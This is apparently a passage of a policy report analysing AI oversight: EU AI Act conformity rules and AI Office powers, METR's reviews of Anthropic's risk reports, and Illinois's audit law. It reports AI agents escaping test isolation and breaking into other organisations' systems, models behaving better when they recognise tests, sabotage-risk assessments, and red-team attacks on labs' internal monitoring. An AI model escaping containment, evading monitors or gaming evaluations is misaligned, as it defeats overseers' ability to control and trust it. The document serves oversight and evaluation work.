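A provider can also decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, so the decision is public, whereas an employer in New York can make the equivalent decision without telling anyone. The July amendments removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the register entry, so outsiders can see which exemption the provider claims but not why it thinks the exemption applies. The exemption is not available for systems that profile people, which would include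 most software that ranks job applicants.

### Late standards and later deadlines

The Act's requirements are general. For instance, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number or a test. Harmonised standards are meant to fill in such details. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the standards acquire legal force when the Commission publishes a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal.

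A provider that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. The provider doesn't have to justify its methods from scratch. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption. The presumption can be unreliable if the standard is weak, or if a company applies the standard badly while declaring that it applied it well.

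The standards are late, which is one reason EU legislators gave in July 2026 for postponing the high-risk rules. They also cited delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. The rules for Annex III uses, which include hiring, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Providers therefore don't yet need a CE mark for hiring software under the Act.

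If the standards are still missing when the rules take effect, biometric systems would need more outside checking. Under the conditions that activeMind.legal reproduces, a biometric provider loses the option of internal control if the standards are incomplete or it hasn't applied them. A hiring company would still assess itself, but against its own reading of the Act.

Notified bodies are also short of time. They can assess only the kinds of system for which an authority has designated them, and the amended Act has separate codes for emotion recognition, generative AI and agentic AI, among others. To avoid a gap, firms already approved under product-safety laws can start assessing AI in those products if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules begin. Most member states were late too. By March 2026, seven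 months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission their main contact point for enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026).

Systems already on sale when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. A company could release hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling it to new customers for years without a conformity assessment. If public authorities use the system, the provider has until August 2030 to comply. The exemption spares companies from redoing old work, but it gives them a reason to release products early and to describe later changes as minor.

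### Signing the Code of Practice

General-purpose models do not get a CE mark, but the Act puts extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

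The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose AI. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies can also comply by other means. In the summer of 2025, Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

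A company that signs the Code claims it will follow it, but the signature is not evidence that it has done so. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but under the July amendments, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The AI Office can therefore examine whether a signatory kept its commitments and met its legal duties.

The safety and security chapter goes further than most of the companies' own frameworks on outside testing. For each systemic risk, a signatory must have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model as well as its own staff. There are two exceptions:

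- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.
- The company looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

Both exceptions are reasonable. Repeating every outside test for a minor update would waste scarce expertise, and a company cannot hire outside evaluators if none are available. But the developer makes the initial judgement in each case. If it underestimates what a new model can do, it may skip the outside evaluation that could have corrected the mistake. A company that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it is hard for anyone else to check whether it has done so.

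Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and, for each model, a Model Report explaining the risk assessment and safeguards. The report is due by the model's release, although a company can send an interim version and finish the full one within 15 business days. It must include any available reports from external evaluators or explain why there were none. The AI Office receives these documents without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

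The public gets much less than the regulator. Companies publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive details. They don't have to publish anything for a model that is similarly safe or safer. For outsiders, the summaries may add little to the system cards many developers already publish. The main gain is that a regulator has the full report and can compare it with the published summary.

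### The AI Office's powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents from model developers, evaluate their models and order them to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The largest developers could therefore owe far more than the $1 million maximum in SB 53.

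Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the rules for evaluations. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model weights, the computers that host the model, and any level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging that would record its tests. Otherwise, the company could learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

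The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. Among other things, it considers whether an expert has had a contract with any AI provider in the previous twelve months. This criterion would address the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own evaluators, but it could also rule out many of the most experienced testers of frontier models.

The Commission has so far publicly confirmed only requests for information. It sent the first formal ones on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Borak (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, with questions about safety, security and how the companies train their models. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional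 questions.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but that doesn't show that answering was optional. Under the Act's new rules for AI systems, a company may decline a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Those rules don't cover general-purpose models, and the Act lets the Commission fine a model developer for failing to comply with an information request.

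OpenAI and Anthropic have also received requests as part of investigations into AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). One case is the attack on Hugging Face, and the other concerns an Anthropic model that gained access to three organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies but confirmed requests about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

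Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The exemption is harder to claim if the model was already on sale, and it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the companies meant to test their agents in isolation, so an accidental escape may not count as a real-world test. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office would have little authority over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, even though it could examine the model in detail after release.

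A Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is less certain whether the EU can build the technical case for doing so. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, roughly one for each company that received a request in August. That may be enough people to read the companies' answers, but probably not to retest more than a few models.

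### One product, two sets of evidence

Suppose a start-up sells software that ranks CVs and runs on a frontier model whose developer has signed the Code. Both the software and the model reach the market after December 2027.

| Step | Hiring software | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The start-up tests the software and keeps the results | The developer tests the model, as do external evaluators unless an exception applies |
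| Main record | A technical file, which stays with the start-up until an authority asks for it | A Model Report, which goes to the AI Office by the time of release |
| Outside approval before sale | None | None |
| Claim of compliance | A signed declaration and a CE mark | A signature on the Code |
| Evidence the public can see | A database entry, the declaration and the instructions for use | Summaries of the framework and the Model Report, where the Code requires them |
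| Who can demand more | A national authority | The AI Office |

An applicant who suspects that the software marks down older women can't ask for the start-up's tests, but can complain to the national authority, which can then ask for them. In New York the employer would have had to publish impact ratios by race and sex. The EU requires providers to look for bias in their data, but the instructions for use must describe performance for particular groups only "when appropriate".

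If the bias comes from the underlying model, the start-up may not have the evidence to explain it, because the cause may lie in training data that only the model's developer has seen. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer will provide, and authorities can fine them if they don't. If the agreement is weak, the start-up could still declare the system compliant without being able to fully examine its most important part.

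The split between regulators could cause similar problems, because the national authority has the complaint and the AI Office has the Model Report. If the model's developer sold the hiring software itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the software. It could then also inspect the company's premises in the EU, which it cannot do when it supervises only a model.

If the start-up had sold software that identifies people from camera footage, without a harmonised standard to follow, an outside assessor called a notified body would have had to examine its technical file and quality management system before the first sale. The public still wouldn't have seen the file.

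### Whether self-assessment is enough

The practical case for self-assessment is that outside checks cost money and take time, and there are not enough qualified assessors. The Act's preamble uses roughly this argument to limit certifiers' role to biometrics "at least in an initial phase", because they have experience with product safety but less with the risks of AI in hiring or education. Requiring notified bodies for everything could have created long queues or pushed inexperienced assessors into approving systems they did not understand.

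Self-assessment also puts responsibility on the company that knows the system best. A provider that signs a false declaration risks having its product withdrawn and being fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The threat of a fine is much weaker for small companies, because the lower of the two figures applies to them. A start-up with €5 million in turnover could be fined at most €150,000. If it thought it had a 5% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be at most €7,500, which is probably less than the cost of careful testing, so the risk of losing customers might be a stronger deterrent.

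Critics object that buyers may mistake a CE mark for outside approval. The mark looks official, and it appears both on products that a notified body has examined and on products that only the seller has checked. If a notified body took part in the conformity assessment, its identification number must follow the mark, and the provider must also show the number in advertising that mentions the mark. A CE mark without a number is a self-declaration, though few job applicants, and probably few employers, will know this.

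The objection weakens the case for giving self-assessed and externally assessed products the same mark, though it does not prove that every system needs an outside assessor. The EU could add a plain label such as "assessed by the seller" at almost no cost, but this would only correct the impression that both kinds of product had been assessed in the same way. A provider can pass its own assessment by choosing to sign, so the mark is informative only to the extent that careless companies expect someone to ask for their files. That will depend on how often national authorities inspect files without first receiving a complaint.

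## METR's reviews of Anthropic, on paper and from inside

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier AI models, can only ask developers for evidence, whereas the EU's AI Office can order them to hand it over. Anthropic has still shown METR a lot of unpublished material since 2025, and by October 2026 METR staff were working in the company's offices. Readers have learned much from the results, but far less than METR has.

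### Checking an argument

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR reviews whether the evidence and reasoning in a report support that conclusion. A compliance auditor would instead check whether Anthropic did what its framework requires. A company could follow every step of its framework and still make a poor argument that the risk is low. It could also break a promise about a safeguard while the risk stays low, because its models are too weak to do much damage.

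There are no agreed criteria for deciding whether a model has dangerous goals, so METR has to rely heavily on its own judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), an essay written in a personal capacity, METR's Ajeya Cotra calls companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather see outsiders investigate the risks themselves and publish their findings, as scientists do.

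Anthropic's 2025 framework promised outside reviews that would cover only procedure. METR's reviews cover substance, so a favourable one does not show that Anthropic followed its procedures.

### Three reviews on paper

Anthropic started with a practice run for obligations that its policy might later impose. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own, against their developers' wishes, in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not zero.

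For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a critique by one of its own teams and samples of data from its tests of the models' behaviour. It also gave METR the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds for autonomy. Sharing that evidence came closest to a compliance check, because an outsider could see the basis for a decision that the framework required.

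METR also interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its verdict would depend on. It asked separately whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers. It had only the company's word for them, so it would have had trouble detecting a careful lie.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which were small. They removed technical details about how the company filters training data and trains models, how the models differ, and what its internal research had achieved. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the unmarked passages were intact.

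The only redactions METR judged important to its assessment were the estimates and details Anthropic used to rule out a large jump in ability from one model to the next. METR agreed that these should stay private, but persuaded Anthropic to tell readers what kind of information it had shared with METR.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main reservation was that Anthropic was too confident that it would notice if a model was reasoning towards bad ends. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues, 6 of them significant, and the published version lists 12, 3 of them significant. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime. The exchange improved the report, but the published review leaves out at least 11 of the original 23 issues, so readers could not judge how good Anthropic's work was before METR helped.

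In March 2026 METR dealt with this by publishing two reviews of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of a corrected version dated 3 March. It told readers to rely on the first review. METR had again read the unredacted report, and its review again covered the redactions. METR (2026) also drew on the model's system card, outside research and its own tests, some of them unpublished.

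METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, which would make Anthropic's results look too good. Anthropic's tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected there was more. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer working before the release would not have had.

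The May 2026 review was the harshest of the three. It covered a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on whether Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, could cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The Risk Report also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself.

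METR wrote that, with only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the release, including METR's own tests of the model. In a pass-or-fail compliance audit, an auditor could not have reported that the conclusion was probably right but the argument for it was inadequate.

This time Anthropic had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the report only summarised the internal tests, the internal monitoring and the survey it relied on. METR had seen some of this material through other projects and did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it. A report with no redactions can therefore still leave out most of its evidence.

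### Four companies at once

In these reviews, METR responded to the argument Anthropic chose. METR set the questions itself for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. It examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know what harm these agents could do inside a company if they tried, why they might try, and whether they would get the chance.

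The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and study unpublished evidence about how they controlled their agents. METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work. Each company received a private report and chose which of its unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but METR says none had editorial control.

METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but the claim is specific and would embarrass METR if it proved false. It also gives readers information they could not get from the redacted text alone.

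METR asked all four companies the same questions about the same month, so readers could compare the companies. But the narrow subject left a lot unexamined. For example, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off on its contractor platforms for that whole month. METR had no particular reason to look there, because it was studying harmful agents rather than harmful users.

METR has tested some safeguards directly. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected systems in use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR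 has not verified this. These exercises come closer than the reviews to an auditor's test of whether a control works. But if a framework promises only "monitoring", the tester has no standard for deciding whether several vulnerabilities breach it.

### A veto that Anthropic did not use

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August Risk Report, the same report that disclosed the missing filters. METR worked only from the internal version of the report, whereas a year earlier it also had interviews and samples of test data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not.

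A company's power to veto reviews makes the published ones harder to interpret, even if the company never uses it. If it can block the worst reviews, the published ones will be more favorable on average than all those evaluators write. Anthropic allowed this review to be published, but that doesn't show how it would treat a more damaging one.

Anthropic's powers over METR's text have varied by project. In September, for example, METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. Anthropic had given METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and ten business days of access to the model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

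| METR's work in 2026 | Anthropic's power over the text | What readers cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | To choose which of its unpublished evidence appeared | What the withheld evidence contains |
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | To review and edit the summary | Which words or omissions came from Anthropic |
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | To veto publication | Whether a harsher review would have appeared |
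| Assessment of AI-accelerated research, 5 November | To redact any non-public information | What the redacted evidence contains |

### Eleven weeks inside

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, dangerous abilities could arrive before companies or regulators are prepared for them. The team published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

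The team's work amounted to about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny. Over eleven weeks, that is roughly half a year's work for one person. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI inside the company. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

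One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and asked a colleague without the same conflict to review that person's work.

METR's access was generous but limited. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

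METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the division of computing power, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But the cancelled check was the part of the project most like an audit, because an outsider with access to the records could check how much computing power a developer uses for safety, whereas the effect of AI on research has to be estimated. Because METR disclosed the cancellation, readers at least know that it did not verify the split.

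METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main published evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By METR's main estimate, the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

| Basis for the estimate | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
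|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using redacted evidence as well | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models, and that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later improvement look too large. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

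METR gave readers information they could not have got from public releases by placing Anthropic's unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones. It dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The internal models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

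METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR gave this little weight. Even if researchers write code 12 times faster, they may still have to wait as long for a training run to finish.

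### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster than it would be without AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

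Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But the gap of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such figure. If, for illustration, the true value is normally distributed around 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, it has a 46% chance of exceeding 2. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would reduce that chance, but a reader told "not yet" would be unlikely to guess that the company considered the opposite plausible.

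METR checked whether the public statement gave readers an accurate picture of the evidence, and it found a problem. An auditor who checked only whether the statement matched Anthropic's best estimate could have passed it. The difference could also matter legally, since SB 53 covers misleading statements as well as false ones. Anthropic could reply that it had given its best estimate in good faith.

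Readers learned about the private wording only because Anthropic had shown it to METR and did not redact METR's account of it. The company deserves credit for that, but the correction came about twelve weeks after the original statement.

Anthropic's August claim compared research with AI to research without it, while METR's finding of "about twice as fast" compared the current pace of improvement with an earlier pace, whatever the cause. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier level. But AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period, so the 1.8 is not directly comparable to Anthropic's figure of just under two.

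The size of the acceleration also affects what Anthropic's policy requires, because the policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra went further, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed.

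On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. METR's review does not settle whether Anthropic should have said so earlier, which is a question of compliance. To settle this, an auditor would need the exact wording of the threshold, the dates on which staff saw each estimate, and a record of who decided that the estimates were not yet high enough.

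### Describing a gap without filling it

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, the company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Brinsa quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

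The reason is plausible. A rival that learned which techniques had sped up Anthropic's research could copy them, and if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing them would add to the danger. Evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping these details secret, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a competitor.

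METR had negotiated some protection for readers. Under the approach to transparency it published in October 2026, METR kept the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It could also share its highest-level conclusions freely. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and stated that the table and notes in the text together covered every redaction important to its conclusions.

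According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence that METR could not describe publicly included estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more from the same computing power), intermediate measures, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. For example, METR could tell readers that it had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But it could not show them the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so other researchers could not point out one that METR had missed.

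METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and METR acknowledged that they had to do so "much more than would be ideal". A description of redacted evidence is most useful when the evidence is simple. If Anthropic had redacted one clear measurement, readers would only have to trust METR to report honestly what it meant.

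The hidden evidence evidently did not move METR's central figure far from the 1.9 in its published analysis. It may have had more effect on METR's confidence and on its view of how much AI contributed. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. If so, the team changed its mind after seeing the evidence, which is some indication that the evidence was strong. Mowshowitz thinks, however, that public information already supported the same conclusion.

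In September, Cotra had set a higher standard, that readers should be able to form their own views from an evaluator's report without having to trust the evaluator's judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing evidence also lets other scientists recognise an evaluator that is careless or too friendly to the company. Cotra thought METR had come close to this standard in its August investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, even though it had not published its prompts or code. The November assessment fell well short of it, mainly because of Anthropic's redactions.

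A UK parliamentary committee has asked for the unredacted report, and Mowshowitz, taking up a suggestion from the journalist Kelsey Piper, urges the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for it. Lawmakers could hire their own experts to study the evidence in confidence. The public would still not see it, but a second group with different interests would have checked METR's interpretation.

### Whether METR is independent

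In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. He compared this to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks, and named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No."

Part of the case comes from METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. In ISO/IEC's terms this is mainly a problem of impartiality, because people may find it hard to write that their friends' work is dangerous, even though Anthropic does not control METR.

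METR's financial independence is harder to judge. METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. METR says companies besides Anthropic also provide this access, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

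METR reported about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. If the RAND money is part of that total, it makes up about a seventh. METR could probably survive without it, which weakens the financial argument but does not remove the conflict. There is also a personal link through Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025.

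Gyges is most persuasive about power. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. The cancelled check on computing power was a small example of this control, though it became known only after Gyges wrote. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. The comparison with banking therefore fails on the most important point, even if every METR employee is scrupulous.

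METR's small size is another weakness. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment showed that a few skilled people can investigate one question well, but they could not also check from week to week whether Anthropic keeps its promises on security, testing and safeguards.

In May 2026 METR found the evidence in one of Anthropic's reports inadequate, and in November, after the essay appeared, it told readers that the company had redacted most of the best evidence. Social ties evidently did not prevent public criticism. But in its reviews of October 2025 and of March, May and November 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk was low. The risk may have been low each time, but the same record could also come from an evaluator that criticises arguments freely and hesitates to reject a conclusion when doing so would force the company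 to act.

A second evaluator working separately on the same evidence could help distinguish these explanations, as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. METR could do that without Anthropic's permission, and at little cost compared with $71 million.

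METR would be harder to replace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in frontier models as well as independence, which includes holding no equity in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. The people who best understand these models often know one another, and many have worked together. An accounting firm with no such ties might be independent enough but struggle to tell whether a model had behaved well only because it recognised a test. METR has the expertise, but it cannot do this work without Anthropic's data, so it falls short of a strict reading of Anthropic's standard for operational independence.

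### What evaluators on the inside could check

The update of 15 October 2026 announced that Anthropic had begun to give a METR team the access that Amodei had promised. EconoTimes reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the team can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the METR team's risk analysis. Anthropic can still require the team to redact some sensitive information.

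Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would make the company less dependent on one organisation's judgement, but only if some of them examine the same questions.

Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to do more than review arguments. Gyges quotes him as wanting them "to verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. That would include auditing compliance. Employee-level access to internal systems would suit this task, because evaluators could look up who approved a release, or compare the date of a test with the date of the decision that relied on it. Such evidence is rarely public and often takes only minutes to read.

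METR's published work on Anthropic up to November 2026 assesses risks, models and safeguards, but does not include an audit of whether the company followed its framework. To produce one, the evaluators would first have to turn the framework's promises into criteria specific enough that Anthropic could fail them. They would also need Anthropic's agreement to publish any failures they found. A finding that an approval was dated after a release would be much easier to publish than an estimate of algorithmic progress, because it would not help a rival build a better model.

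## Illinois's law requiring annual audits

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. By contrast, METR could publish such a check on Anthropic only with the company's agreement. California and New York already had similar laws on frameworks, but Illinois is the first state to require an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy lobbying, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

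### Which companies need an audit

Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the audit rules. They apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California uses the same two thresholds. The law firm Akerman estimates that perhaps a dozen companies meet both.

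The 10^26 threshold counts the operations used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training run, so a company can't stay below it by splitting the training into stages. But the framework has to cover only models above the threshold. If a developer learned to build an equally dangerous model with 8 × 10^25 operations, it could leave that model out of the framework, and the auditor would have no duty to examine it.

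The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A company that first meets the thresholds after that date has 90 days to hire one. The Act does not set a deadline for finishing an audit or specify which months the audit must cover. An auditor who started on the first day could examine the design of a company's controls, but would have little record of how they worked under the new law. The first informative reports may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

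### Choosing and paying the auditor

An early version of the bill had so little detail on auditors that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, thought a "next-door neighbor" could do the job. Legislators then added qualifications, according to *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026). The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in a few specialists. The state does not license or approve auditors.

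A company may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make any payment depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a more lenient one next year. The law also doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve the same client. Gujarat had a three-year limit, and many of its auditors still reported false readings.

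The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the company clearly counts, but it is less clear whether the term covers consulting contracts or the free use of models that METR accepts from developers. The auditor's report must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages those conflicts.

### What the auditor can see

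The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor with few notes will have little evidence to support the report if someone later questions it.

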